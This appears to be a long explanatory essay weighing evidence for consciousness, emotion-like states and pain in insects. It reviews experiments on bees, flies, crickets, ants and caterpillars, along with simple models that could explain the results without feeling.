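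They also propose tests that would bear more directly on awareness. In one, a cue appears on the side opposite to where a target will appear. People and monkeys that consciously see the cue respond faster to the target, presumably because they learn to look the other way. A cue too faint or brief for awareness slows them down, probably because it draws attention to the wrong side. Nobody has reported this reversal in bees. It would be better evidence of awareness than accurate choices alone, but two circuits with different thresholds could also produce it. Weak signals might reach only a circuit for turning towards things, while strong ones also reach a circuit that has learned to look the other way.

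In a wagering test, a bee could choose between a small safe reward and a larger one that it would get only if its previous choice was right. It would be telling if a bee bet well on some kinds of stimuli but, like GY, bet on others as if it did not know, despite choosing accurately. Perry and Barron (2013) partly tested opting out in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, by letting bees leave a visual task without choosing. The bees left more often when the task was hard, and did better on the trials they stayed for. Perry and Barron acknowledged that simple learned associations might explain this, for example if bees had learned to avoid the displays that most often led to punishment. They did not test for accurate choices without confidence, the pattern seen in blindsight.

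Flies may also show perceptual rivalry, in which perception switches between two conflicting images while the images stay the same. Tamietto and colleagues cite work on flies in which activity in the visual parts of the brain alternated before the behaviour switched. When people experience rivalry, what they consciously see switches too. In flies, two steering commands could be competing, with no change in what the fly sees.

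### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch's proposal does not depend on any one test. He assumes that perceiving something consciously makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to use on it than perceiving it unconsciously. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis and argues that it is compatible with all the main theories of consciousness, though it excludes the view that conscious perception has no effect on thinking. He suggests three abilities that may belong to the cluster.

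The most studied example is conditioning with a gap between the two stimuli. A person hears a tone, and a second after it ends, a puff of air hits the eye. In experiments by Clark and Squire, people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of the connection between the tone and the puff. When the tone and the puff overlapped, distracted people who did not notice the connection could still learn, although other researchers dispute that result.

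Another candidate is rapid reversal learning. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, then reversed what the arrowheads meant. On some trials, another image followed the arrowheads so quickly that people did not consciously see them. People adjusted to the reversal within 100 trials if they had seen the arrowheads and failed to adjust if they had not. The third candidate, learning that connects different senses, has the weakest support. One experiment found that people could link sounds and images without being aware of either, but Birch doubts that it excluded everyone who had heard the sounds.

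Bees have at least part of this cluster:

- Honeybees learned to expect sugar about five seconds after an odour, but there was no sign that they had learned the length of the gap, which is the part linked to awareness in people. In a separate experiment, bumblebees that received a second helping of sugar after 6, 12 or 36 seconds waited on average for a third of the interval before trying to feed again.
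- Bees reverse a learned association between colour and nectar well within 100 trials.
- Bumblebees that had found sugar with a cross-shaped or circular pattern of scent later preferred visual patterns of the same shape. They may have been born with some of this ability rather than learning it.

Birch does not think finding all three abilities in bees would be enough, since a sceptic could say that bees do these things without experience even if people cannot. The next step would be to mask the stimuli. If one kind of mask stopped all three abilities in bees but left simple conditioning intact, as it is supposed to in people, the abilities would seem to come from a single process, and the mask would seem to have worked. When Birch wrote in 2020, nobody had tried this in bees, and he took no side on whether bees are conscious.

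A mask might also simply weaken the signal, in which case bees would fail the hardest tasks first whether or not they have experience. Experimenters could check this by dimming an unmasked stimulus until bees did as badly with it on a simple task as they did with the masked one. Suppose both reduced accuracy from 95% to 85%. If bees could still learn rapid reversals with the dim stimulus but not with the masked one, a weaker signal would be a poor explanation for the failure. The experiment would be difficult, partly because bees can follow much faster flicker than people can, so mask timings that work on people may not work on bees.

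### Judging a brain without a cortex

Losing V1 is disastrous for human vision because primates depend on V1 so heavily. Tamietto and colleagues suggest that, as the cortex evolved, it took over visual work that older parts of the brain once did. A blindsight patient's superior colliculus is therefore part of a system that normally relies on the cortex. A bee, by contrast, has not lost any part of its visual system. Insects and vertebrates have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, so a bee's lack of V1 is as little use for judging whether it has experience as its lack of lungs is for judging whether it breathes.

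The superior colliculus and the lobula, part of the insect optic lobe, both register motion, looming and the location of objects. But the lobula also sends signals to the mushroom bodies, and the central brain has dense connections back to the visual areas. Tamietto and colleagues think that damage to V1 removes awareness because visual information no longer spreads widely through the brain, and that the bee's connections might spread it with far fewer neurons. If so, a bee would be more like a sighted person than a blindsight patient. This is speculation, and it depends on a theory of consciousness that other researchers reject. Birch notes that blindsight is also a problem for the midbrain theory of consciousness, since patients have an intact midbrain but still say they see nothing.

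Blindsight shows that at least one kind of animal can locate a light or avoid an obstacle with little or no awareness of it, so such behaviour is weaker evidence of experience in other animals. It doesn't show that insects have equally little awareness. Masking experiments avoid part of this problem because they compare the same bee's performance under slightly different conditions, instead of comparing a bee with a brain-damaged person. But researchers still rely on human reports to learn which abilities go with awareness, and a bee could have experience that makes none of those abilities easier.

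## Flies and bees that stay wary after a threat has passed

After a brief shadow passes over a fruit fly, the fly may keep running for another 10 to 20 seconds. This lasting wariness can reveal more about the fly's state than an escape jump can.

In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) put fruit flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead. Its shadow slid across the flies' view instead of growing like a looming disc. Gibson told Vice that the arena was 30 millimetres across and that each test lasted about five minutes and included roughly ten shadows. The flies walked faster, hopped more and occasionally froze. Speed and hopping increased with the number and frequency of shadows. Thornquist, who summarised the work for a Harvard science site, cautions that only a small fraction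 of the flies hopped and that stronger stimulation made them move only a little more.

The team also let hungry flies gather on a patch of food. The shadows drove them off, and they did not return right away. Thornquist puts the delay at nearly a minute, but a statement from Caltech, where the team worked, says the flies left the food for only several seconds. The flies stayed away longer after more shadows.

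### Four features of an emotion-like state

David Anderson, who ran the laboratory, and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs had proposed a way to study such states without first deciding whether to call them fear or anxiety. They listed features that emotions share, which they call emotion primitives. The Caltech statement illustrates them with a gunshot. The sound is unpleasant (valence), people who hear it behave differently for several minutes (persistence), and ten shots frighten them more than one (scaling). The fourth feature, generalisation, has two parts, which Caltech counts separately. The fear interrupts whatever people are doing, such as eating lunch, and it can make them react the same way to something unrelated, such as a car backfiring.

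The flies clearly showed persistence, since a simple reflex would have ended soon after the shadow passed. They also showed scaling, though Thornquist's caution applies to it. Other threats have longer effects than the shadow does. According to the review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, puffs of air leave flies more active for about ten minutes.

The evidence for valence is less direct. Gibson argues that starving flies want to eat, so a shadow that makes them leave food must be negative for them. But if the shadow simply made flies run, they would also leave the food, even if the shadow weren't negative for them. A better test would be to pair the shadow with an odour and see whether flies later avoided the odour on its own.

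The food experiment supports the first part of generalisation, because the shadow affected feeding flies as well as walking ones. Similar shadows also make male flies break off courtship, unless they are already close to mating. The best evidence for the second part comes from a later experiment, reported in *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*. According to IRCN (2023), a research institute in Tokyo, flies that had just been threatened ran away from a certain visual object, but calm flies did not react to it.

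### One quantity that builds up and drains away

Gibson and colleagues could reproduce their results with a model called a leaky integrator. It works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each shadow pours in a cupful, and the fuller the bucket, the faster it drains. If each shadow adds an amount a, shadows come T seconds apart, and the level drains with a time constant of τ seconds, then the level just after the nth shadow is:

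A = a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), where r = e^(−T/τ)

Suppose the fly goes back to the food when the level has drained to some threshold h. It then stays away for:

t = τ ln(A/h)

If a = 1, h = 0.5, T = 5 seconds and τ = 20 seconds (illustrative values, not the team's), one shadow keeps the fly away for 14 seconds, two for 25 and ten for 42. More shadows never raise the delay above about 44 seconds, because the bucket eventually drains as much between shadows as each shadow adds.

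A robot could produce the same persistence and scaling with a capacitor that each shadow charges and a resistor that slowly drains it, so these features are weak evidence of experience. Grau's experiments on rats with severed spinal cords showed that lasting after-effects do not even require a brain.

The robot would need only a little more wiring to generalise. Its designer could make the charge on the capacitor reduce the robot's attraction to a charging station and increase its tendency to back away from dark objects. After a shadow, it would then leave its "food" and shy away from a harmless box. Animals may do something similar. *Threat gates visual aversion* cites work on fish in which a startling sound makes them startle more at a looming object, perhaps because the two signals converge on the same neurons. Generalisation is good evidence that several of the fly's behaviours depend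 on a shared state rather than each having a separate after-effect, but it does not show that the fly feels that state.

### Separate neurons for jumping and staying away

The model does not show where in the fly such a state might be, but experiments on harmful heat offer some clues. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* describes about 30 sensory neurons that spread over the fly's abdomen and respond to the touch of a 40 °C probe. The researchers made these neurons sensitive to red light, then lit two opposite quarters of a round arena. Flies jumped, ran and moved out of the lit quarters. They kept avoiding those quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light went off, although they were still walking at close to their normal speed. Activating most other kinds of touch and position sensors had only brief effects, such as grooming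 or pausing.

The heat-sensitive neurons make nearly half of their synapses onto ascending neurons, which carry signals from the nerve cord to the brain. For touch bristles and leg position sensors, the share is under 30%. The team then used light to activate three groups of ascending neurons, each labelled in a different genetic line of flies.

| Line | Walking faster | More jumping | Lasting avoidance | Main connections |
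|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS51024 | Yes | Yes | No | Giant fibres and other take-off circuits |
| IS35283 | Yes | No | No | Circuits that control walking |
| SS01159 | Yes | No | Yes | Areas involved in learned avoidance, including routes to dopamine neurons |

Jumping and lasting avoidance of a place can therefore each occur without the other in flies. This is another reason not to treat a fast escape as a sign of a longer-lasting negative state.

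The team activated these neurons but did not silence any, so the results show that each group can produce the behaviour, but not that a burned fly needs that group to produce it. The SS01159 line also labels a broader set of neurons than the other two, so the avoidance could come from only a few of the neurons the light activated.

The researchers also stimulated the sensory neurons in headless flies. These flies kicked and groomed the stimulated part of the abdomen but never walked in a coordinated way. The escape therefore requires the brain, unlike the leg-raising that Horridge studied in headless insects. The researchers suggest that chemicals that adjust neurons' activity may keep the fly in an altered state after the stimulus ends, but they have not tested this.

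### Shaken honeybees

Anxious people tend to expect the worst when information is ambiguous. Animal welfare researchers look for this tendency in animals with judgement-bias tests, which they developed for animals such as rats and have since used on dogs and starlings. They teach animals that one signal means something good and another something bad, stress some of the animals, and then present signals in between. According to the review *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, the only invertebrates researchers have tested this way so far are honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

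*Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) reports the first test for pessimistic bias in an invertebrate. The researchers harnessed honeybees and gave each one 12 training trials with two mixtures of the same two odours. A 1:9 mixture came with sugar, and a 9:1 mixture came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar. A bee that expects sugar extends its mouthparts. The researchers then shook half of the bees on a laboratory mixer for 60 seconds to imitate a honey badger digging into the nest. Within five minutes, they began testing all the bees with the two trained mixtures and three new ones in between.

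The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 unshaken ones to extend their mouthparts to the 9:1 mixture and to the new mixture closest to it. They responded to the 1:9 mixture as often as before (p = 0.706), so they had not stopped responding to odours altogether. In other bees, the same shaking reduced dopamine in the blood by about half, serotonin by about two-thirds and octopamine by more than a quarter.

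Better odour discrimination explains the shaken bees' responses about as well as the increased expectation of punishment that Bateson and colleagues propose. The biggest effect was on the 9:1 mixture, which was not ambiguous, since the bees had been trained on it. Many bees had not learned the difference well and still responded to that mixture as if it meant sugar. If shaking made them better at telling odours apart, they would show the same pattern, responding less to the 9:1 mixture and its neighbour and no less to the 1:9 mixture.

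### Making bees choose

Bateson's bees could show that they expected something bad only by not responding, and an animal may also fail to respond because it is tired, distracted or not hungry. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias*, instead had bumblebees choose between two chambers. When a screen showed one colour, say blue, the left chamber held 50% sugar solution and the right held water. When it showed green, the right chamber held 30% sugar solution and the left held water. The team varied the colours and sides between bees. Once a bee had chosen correctly in at least 80% of its last 20 trials, it was tested with blue, green or one of three colours in between, and both chambers held only water.

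Before each test colour, the team shook 16 bees for a minute, trapped another 16 for three seconds with a sponge on a robotic arm, and left 16 more undisturbed. Every bee chose a chamber every time, and all chose correctly for the two trained colours. Both kinds of stress made bees less likely to choose the high-reward chamber (p < 0.01 for shaking, p = 0.026 for trapping).

The team described the choices with a version of signal detection theory, the account of faint stimuli that also bears on blindsight. Number the colours from C = 1 (the high-reward colour) to C = 5 (the low-reward colour). The probability of choosing the high-reward chamber is then:

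P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ))

B is the colour value at which the bee is equally likely to choose either chamber, and σ is the amount of noise in its perception. In the best fit, σ was 0.56 for all three groups, but B was 3.38 for undisturbed bees, 2.55 for shaken bees and 2.68 for trapped bees. For the middle colour, C = 3, these values give an undisturbed bee a 66% chance of choosing the high-reward chamber, compared with 31% for a shaken bee and 36% for a trapped one. Stress moved the boundary without changing how well the bees told colours apart, so the main alternative explanation of Bateson's results does not apply here.

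Loss of appetite is also a poor explanation. In a separate test, 12 bees from each treatment drank 50% sugar solution at similar rates (p = 0.424). Even if stressed bees no longer cared which sugar solution was stronger, that alone would move B only to the midpoint, 3, but B moved past it. Procenko and colleagues conclude that stressed bees acted as if a high reward had become less likely. In training, it was available on half the trials. The shift in B corresponds to an estimated probability of 6% if the bees valued the two rewards as before, or 18% if they had stopped preferring the stronger solution.

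These percentages describe the bees' choices, and a bee need not calculate probabilities to make them. Stress could act directly on B. The experiment also had only 16 bees per group, and the person who ran it and scored the videos knew which bees had been stressed. Still, the team had registered its hypothesis and analysis in advance, and two different stressors had similar effects. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a threat changes how bees judge an ambiguous signal.

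The bees' choices mattered because speed alone may not distinguish a good state from a bad one. In an earlier experiment, bumblebees that received a surprise drop of sugar flew faster towards an ambiguous colour, and the researchers took the speed as a sign of optimism. But Procenko's trapped bees also chose faster than undisturbed ones, although their choices were more pessimistic. Speed may reflect general arousal, which can rise in both states. The surprise sugar also warmed the bees' bodies, and other work links this warming to a stronger drive to forage. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so explaining the result by motivation only replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. This reply does little to show that bees feel anything, because a drive to forage can direct behaviour whether or not the bee feels it.

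Researchers still use tests in which the animal either responds or does nothing. Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025) used one in *Age and attitude* to study whether honeybees with a shortened life expectancy judge signals differently.

### Bees that see spiders on safe flowers

Crab spiders hide on flowers and seize visiting insects. Chittka and colleagues describe an experiment in which bumblebees foraged on artificial flowers, a minority of which carried plastic crab spiders. If a bee landed on one of these, sponge-covered pincers held it briefly. The bees learned to reject most flowers with spiders. They also began to hesitate at every flower and scan it before landing, and sometimes rejected a safe flower even after scanning it. Chittka and colleagues write that the bees behaved as if they had hallucinated a spider.

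Accepting more false alarms makes sense when failing to detect a spider is dangerous. Suppose each flower has a score for how much it resembles one with a spider. Scores average 0 for safe flowers and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and 10 in every 100 flowers are dangerous. A bee that rejects only flowers scoring above 1.5 will land on about 3 dangerous flowers and wrongly reject 6 safe ones. If it lowers the limit to 0.5, it will land on fewer than 1 dangerous flower but reject 28 safe ones. Lowering the limit benefits the bee if one attack does more harm than missing about nine meals, which seems likely for an attack that could kill.

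So a bee can give false alarms without picturing a spider, just as a smoke detector can go off because of toast. Unlike the detector, the bee has learned its threshold, but that learning could consist of adjusting a single number. Better evidence for a "hallucination" would be signs that the bee expected a spider in a particular place, such as approaching a safe flower from the side that a hidden spider could not reach.

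### Emotion without a claim about feeling

According to Chittka and colleagues, Forel saw ants that had lost a battle retreat from later fights, neglect their work and eat their own brood, and he called their condition "hopeless abandon". The name describes a lasting change in behaviour and also implies a feeling. Anderson and Adolphs define an emotion as an internal brain state that has certain general properties and can exist without conscious feelings. Anderson says that conscious feelings can be studied only in humans, and Gibson says that the fly experiments cannot answer whether flies have feelings. Bateson and colleagues make no claim about what bees feel. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, which looked for signs of such internal states in flies exploring a small arena, states that its results provide no information about conscious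 feelings.

An insect could have an emotion-like state in this sense and feel nothing, but the state could still be evidence of feeling if such states are rarer in animals without experience. Someone might put the probability of the whole pattern, from lasting wariness to pessimistic choices, at 0.8 in an insect with experience and 0.5 in one without. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6, enough to raise a prior of 0.20 to 0.29. Multiplying separate ratios for persistence, scaling and generalisation would be a mistake, since one quantity that falls slowly could produce all three. Altered judgement adds somewhat more evidence. If surprise sugar makes bees optimistic, their state must have a direction, good or bad, as well as a strength. A designer could give a robot two such quantities, but simple machines and severed spinal cords are not known to show anything like this.

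In people, negative feelings reliably go with pessimistic judgements, but the judgements might not depend on the feelings. Experimenters could test this by exposing people to a threat too faint to notice and asking them to interpret ambiguous signals. If the participants became just as pessimistic while reporting that they felt fine, a bee's pessimism would be much weaker evidence that it feels bad.

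Drug effects do not settle the question either. Crickets that repeatedly lose fights enter a lasting state that resembles depression, and drugs that act on serotonin make them more resilient. Chittka and colleagues doubt that antidepressants would relieve helplessness in an animal whose brain had been disconnected. They may be right about antidepressants, but naltrexone restored learning in the severed spinal cords of Grau's rats, so a drug can reverse a harmful after-effect of shocks that the brain never registered.

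Bateson and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts pessimistic choices as confirmation that a dog or rat is anxious must accept the same conclusion for a honeybee. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on the test alone. But most people were already confident that dogs have feelings, partly because dogs' brains resemble human ones. A sceptic who considered feelings much less likely in bees to begin with can give the test equal weight in both animals and still doubt that bees have them, as long as the sceptic admits that the confidence about dogs came mostly from something other than the test.

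## Injured and heated insects

In 1984 the entomologist C. H. Eisemann and colleagues described how severely injured insects had behaved. A locust kept eating while a mantis ate it. A half-dissected tsetse fly flew in to feed. Caterpillars fed while fly larvae bored into them, and insects with a crushed foot pressed it to the ground as hard as before. The team knew of no insect that limped or nursed a wound. According to Elwood's *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025), they concluded that pain was highly unlikely in invertebrates, except perhaps octopuses and their relatives, though they accepted that nobody can settle the matter by sharing another animal's experience.

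A passing shadow or a minute of shaking can leave an insect wary but does not injure it. If insects feel pain, signs of it should be easiest to find after an injury, which is why the 1984 list became one of the most quoted arguments against insect pain. Several recent experiments test the claim behind the list.

### From nociception to pain

Insects have nociceptors, nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli. The argument that insects also feel pain relies on an analogy with people. In people, pain prompts withdrawal from harm, but it also competes with other needs, teaches them what to avoid, makes them tend the injured part and eases with the right drug. If an insect's response to harm has the same features, the insect is more likely to feel pain. The argument is circular if a researcher calls the stimulus painful at the start, a mistake that Elwood finds in an early review.

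Researchers look for responses that depend on what else the animal stands to lose, as in Elwood's experiments on hermit crabs. He and Mirjam Appel gave crabs slowly increasing electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs first flinched at the same voltage whether they had a kind of shell that crabs prefer or one they like much less, but they left the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. The flinch looks like a reflex, since it did not depend on which shell the crab had. A reflex does not explain why crabs gave up the poorer shells more readily.

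Jonathan Birch, Andrew Crump and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight criteria for a 2021 review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The first four concern the nervous system and the last four behaviour:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nociceptors are connected to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics, or the body's own equivalents, change its response to harmful stimuli.
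5. It trades off avoiding harm against getting a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending or guarding the injured part.
7. It learns associations with harmful stimuli, beyond just becoming more or less sensitive to them.
8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

Meeting seven or eight criteria counts as very strong evidence, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme to six large insect orders.

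| Insects | Criteria met | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
| Adult bees, wasps, ants and sawflies | 4 | Substantial |
| Adult butterflies and moths; adult crickets and grasshoppers | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Young cockroaches and termites, fly larvae, caterpillars in their last stage | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Adult beetles and most other young insects | Fewer than 3 | Weaker |

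The review found no good evidence that any of these insects fails a criterion, so a low score often means that few people have tested for it. ScienceAlert makes this point about crickets and their relatives, which researchers had rarely tested even though the house cricket is one of the most widely farmed insects.

The grades also give the criteria equal weight, although some are harder to meet than others. Most adult insects have nociceptors and mushroom bodies, so they start with two points, or three if someone has traced the connection between them. An engineer would expect any well-designed small animal to have these features. The seventh criterion is not much harder to meet, since even a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to hold a leg where it avoids a shock. The fifth and sixth are harder, and most of the new evidence concerns them.

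### Hot feeders and sweeter sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues tested the fifth criterion in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022). Bumblebees could drink from feeders of two colours. Feeders of one colour always held 40% sugar solution, and feeders of the other colour held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the test. The team then heated the feeders that always held 40% to 55 °C, a harmful temperature, and left the others cool.

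When the hot and cool feeders both held 40% sugar, the bees avoided the hot ones. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees drank from the hot ones. A withdrawal reflex cannot easily explain this, because the hot feeders had the same temperature and sugar in every test, and only the sugar in the cool feeders changed. This also rules out the idea that a strong sweet taste numbs the bees' heat sensors. The bees used learned colours to choose between feeders, so the brain must have been involved. Lars Chittka, who led the work, told IFLScience that such flexibility "is consistent with the capacity of a subjective experience of pain".

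It is also consistent with subtraction. Suppose a bee stores a sugar value for each colour and takes off a fixed amount c for heat. If S₁ is the sugar in the hot feeder and S₂ the sugar in the cool one, it might choose the hot feeder with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S₁ − S₂ − c)/σ))

where σ is the amount of noise in the choice. Say that heat cancels out 20 percentage points of sugar and that σ is 8 points. The bee then picks the hot feeder 8% of the time when the cool one holds 40% sugar, 22% of the time at 30%, 50% at 20% and 78% at 10%. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is the one the team found, and a vending machine could do the arithmetic.

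Hunger might explain the bees' choices without any comparison between heat and sugar. Bees whose only alternative was weak sugar may have been hungrier, and starved fruit flies respond less to harmful heat, so these bees may have noticed the heat less. Feeding every bee to the same level just before the choice would help distinguish the two explanations.

Still, the experiment is better evidence of experience than a simple withdrawal is. To make this trade-off, a nervous system has to compare harm and food on something like a common scale, or at least let one change the effect of the other. In people, this seems to depend partly on how much something hurts.

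### Bees and crickets that groom a heated antenna

The claim that insects never tend an injury went untested for decades. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, found only anecdotes for and against it. They touched one antenna of 30 bumblebees with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C and one antenna of 28 others with an unheated iron, and left 24 untouched. Then they filmed each bee for 25 minutes.

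In the first two minutes, the heated bees groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the cold iron groomed the touched antenna for 1.2 seconds and the other for 0.6, which was not a significant difference. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed a touched antenna much more than an untouched one, but whether the iron had been hot made no significant difference. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the nociceptive signal had faded after about two minutes, and they had deliberately chosen a temperature that does no lasting harm.

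They count this as a fifth criterion for bees, wasps and ants, which moves the group from "substantial" to "strong". The five criteria are nociceptors, integrative brain regions, trade-offs, learning and self-protection.

In May 2026, Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues at the University of Sydney published a similar test on house crickets, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*. The design was stronger because each cricket went through all three treatments (hot probe, unheated probe and no contact), so each animal could be compared with itself, and because the experiment was fully blinded. The crickets groomed the antenna about twice as often after the hot probe as in the other conditions, according to Newser, and for roughly four times as long. The extra grooming lasted through the early part of the observation period instead of stopping after a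 flinch.

"Flexible" may be too strong a word for the crickets' grooming. The team tested crickets in calmer and more stressful surroundings, and the surroundings had no effect on grooming. This consistency makes the result more reliable, but it is also what one would expect of a fixed routine. The crickets did, however, direct their grooming at a target.

Grooming aimed at the injured spot is weak evidence of experience. Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords move a leg roughly towards the site of a harmful stimulus, although those old studies reported no sample sizes or controls. Rats without a forebrain also lick the spot, but they stop when the contact stops, whereas the bees and crickets kept grooming. However, a heated antenna may keep sending signals after the iron is removed, in which case the insects were also responding to a current stimulus.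 Recordings from the antennal nerve would show how long the signals last. If an insect kept grooming well after they ended, the comparison with the rats would be harder to make.

Studies of people give another reason to connect grooming with pain. Touching a sore spot reduces how much it hurts, even when the heat is an illusion and no nociceptor is firing, so rubbing can relieve the feeling itself. We don't know whether it does anything similar for a cricket, and rubbing an antenna could also be useful just for removing whatever is on it.

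### Ants that become more sensitive to heat

A warm shower can make people with a bad sunburn wince. Doctors call this allodynia, which is pain from a normally harmless stimulus. Hyperalgesia is an exaggerated response to a stimulus that would hurt anyway. In insects, researchers can measure only behaviour, so the terms refer to a response that starts at a weaker stimulus or rises faster as the stimulus gets stronger.

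Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, tested the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, for allodynia and hyperalgesia. They first checked which temperatures ants avoid. Ants given a choice between room temperature and 32 °C spent slightly more time on the warm side, but when the warm side was 38 °C, they spent only 39% of their time there. The researchers then anaesthetised 300 ants. They cut the foot off one middle leg of 100, held a 150 °C soldering iron against the same foot of another 100 for ten seconds, and only handled the rest. After 20 minutes, one day and four days, they put the ants on a plate that warmed in steps from 25 to 42 °C.

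For each group they noted the lowest temperature at which the ants moved significantly more than they had at 30 to 34 °C. After four days the results were:

| Measure | Handled only | Foot cut off | Foot burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 38 °C | 36 °C | 40 °C |
| Share of time moving | 40 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |

The ants with an amputated foot responded at temperatures two degrees lower than the handled ants on both measures. Losing the sensors in a foot should make an ant less responsive, so Vorjans and colleagues think the injury made the ants more sensitive. A scalpel injury also changed the response to heat, which points to a change in the central nervous system and not only at the wound.

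The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. A day after the injury, the threshold at which ants began to move more was 38 °C in all three groups. By the fourth day it was still 38 °C for the injured ants but had risen to 40 °C for the handled ants. The difference appeared because the healthy ants changed, perhaps by getting used to the plate. It would be interesting if injury stopped ants from getting used to heat, but that wouldn't show that injury makes mild heat unpleasant. The thresholds also come from separate significance tests in steps of two degrees, so a small difference between groups could shift a threshold by two degrees.

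The evidence for hyperalgesia was less consistent. Amputated ants sped up more steeply with heat after one day but not after four, and that result also changed somewhat when the team accounted for testing the same unmarked ants repeatedly. The results for burned ants are hard to interpret because only 70 survived to the fourth day, compared with 87 handled and 85 amputated ants, and their slow walking may just reflect a badly damaged leg.

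The mechanism is better known in fruit flies. Flies that have lost a leg try to escape from 38 °C, which intact flies tolerate, and they still do so three weeks later. The injury kills inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord, so signals that those neurons would have damped get through. A headless fly cannot complete the escape, so the brain contributes. But the lasting change is a loss of inhibition in the cord, which is no more obviously felt than the lasting effects of shock on a rat's severed spinal cord. Long-term sensitivity shows that an injury can keep affecting an insect after the damage is done, but it is modest evidence of felt pain.

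### When an injured insect carries on

The ant experiment also produced limping, which Eisemann's team had never seen in an insect. In a separate test, 13 of 30 burned ants limped after 20 minutes, compared with one of 30 handled ants. Ants are an apt choice for this test because, according to *Six-legged suffering* in The Biologist, their normal behavior with broken legs is a long-standing argument against insect pain. However, the people scoring the limps knew which ants had been burned, and a damaged leg can cause a limp mechanically, without pain. A limp that disappeared when the ant received a painkiller would be much better evidence of pain.

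Other work suggests that an insect can detect harm and hold back its response. In *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent ‘sphinx’ state*, Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues (2025) studied the tobacco hornworm, a large caterpillar that sometimes freezes with its head tucked under and its front end swollen. This looks more like a defence than the resting posture earlier researchers took it for, because none of 20 caterpillars left alone for a day adopted it, while a tap on the head or a moving perch triggered it.

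The team painted small black patches on the caterpillars and heated them with an infrared laser. An active caterpillar strikes at the heat or pulls away from it. A caterpillar in the sphinx posture was significantly less likely to do either (11 caterpillars, 119 trials, p = 0.009), and longer pulses gave the same result in another 20 animals. Caterpillars whose brains the team had disconnected did not enter the posture, although they can still crawl. The brain can therefore reduce the response to harm, as the human brain can.

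This weakens the old argument, because a caterpillar that doesn't react may still have registered the damage. Kondakath and colleagues cite similar suppression while parasitic wasps emerge through the caterpillar's skin, which is close to one of Eisemann's examples. People also sometimes react little to serious injuries. Henry Beecher, an American army doctor, reported in 1946 that about three-quarters of badly wounded soldiers did not want pain relief when he asked them, though they were capable of feeling pain.

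The reply has limits. Beecher's soldiers often felt little pain, so if the comparison holds, the locust in the mantis's grip may have felt none at that moment. The caterpillars also responded less fully to a harmless touch on a leg, which suggests that the posture reduces movement in general rather than pain in particular. Suppression is a good explanation for how insects behave in an emergency, but it doesn't explain well why one would walk on a crushed foot when nothing is chasing it. The 1984 observations had no measurements or controls, so it is unclear how common that is. The claim that insects ignore injuries no longer holds as a general rule, but it is still a useful reminder that many insects respond to severe injuries far less than a mammal would.

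### Injured honeybees and morphine

An injured animal that seeks out a painkiller would meet the eighth criterion, which many researchers regard as the most direct. Groening, Venini and Srinivasan tested honeybees for this behaviour in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017). They attached a continuously pinching clip to one leg of some bees and cut a foot off others. The bees could choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine.

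The clip made no difference to how much morphine bees drank. Bees that had lost a foot drank more morphine than uninjured ones, but they also drank more overall, and the morphine solution made up no larger a share of the total. The team attributed the extra drinking to the additional energy a wounded bee needs for its immune response. The review *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* found evidence from insects on each of its six behavioural criteria, but no evidence that insects prefer painkillers or local anaesthetics.

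The usual reply is that morphine may not relieve a bee's pain. If insects dampen pain by other chemical routes, a bee would have no reason to choose morphine even if its leg hurt. Elwood describes a similar problem with crabs. Early experiments found that morphine reduced their response to shocks, and reviewers took that as a sign of pain relief. But when Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs that could enter a dark shelter and be shocked there, the drug mostly stopped them from walking. In a later test, it had no effect on how they treated a leg injected with acid.

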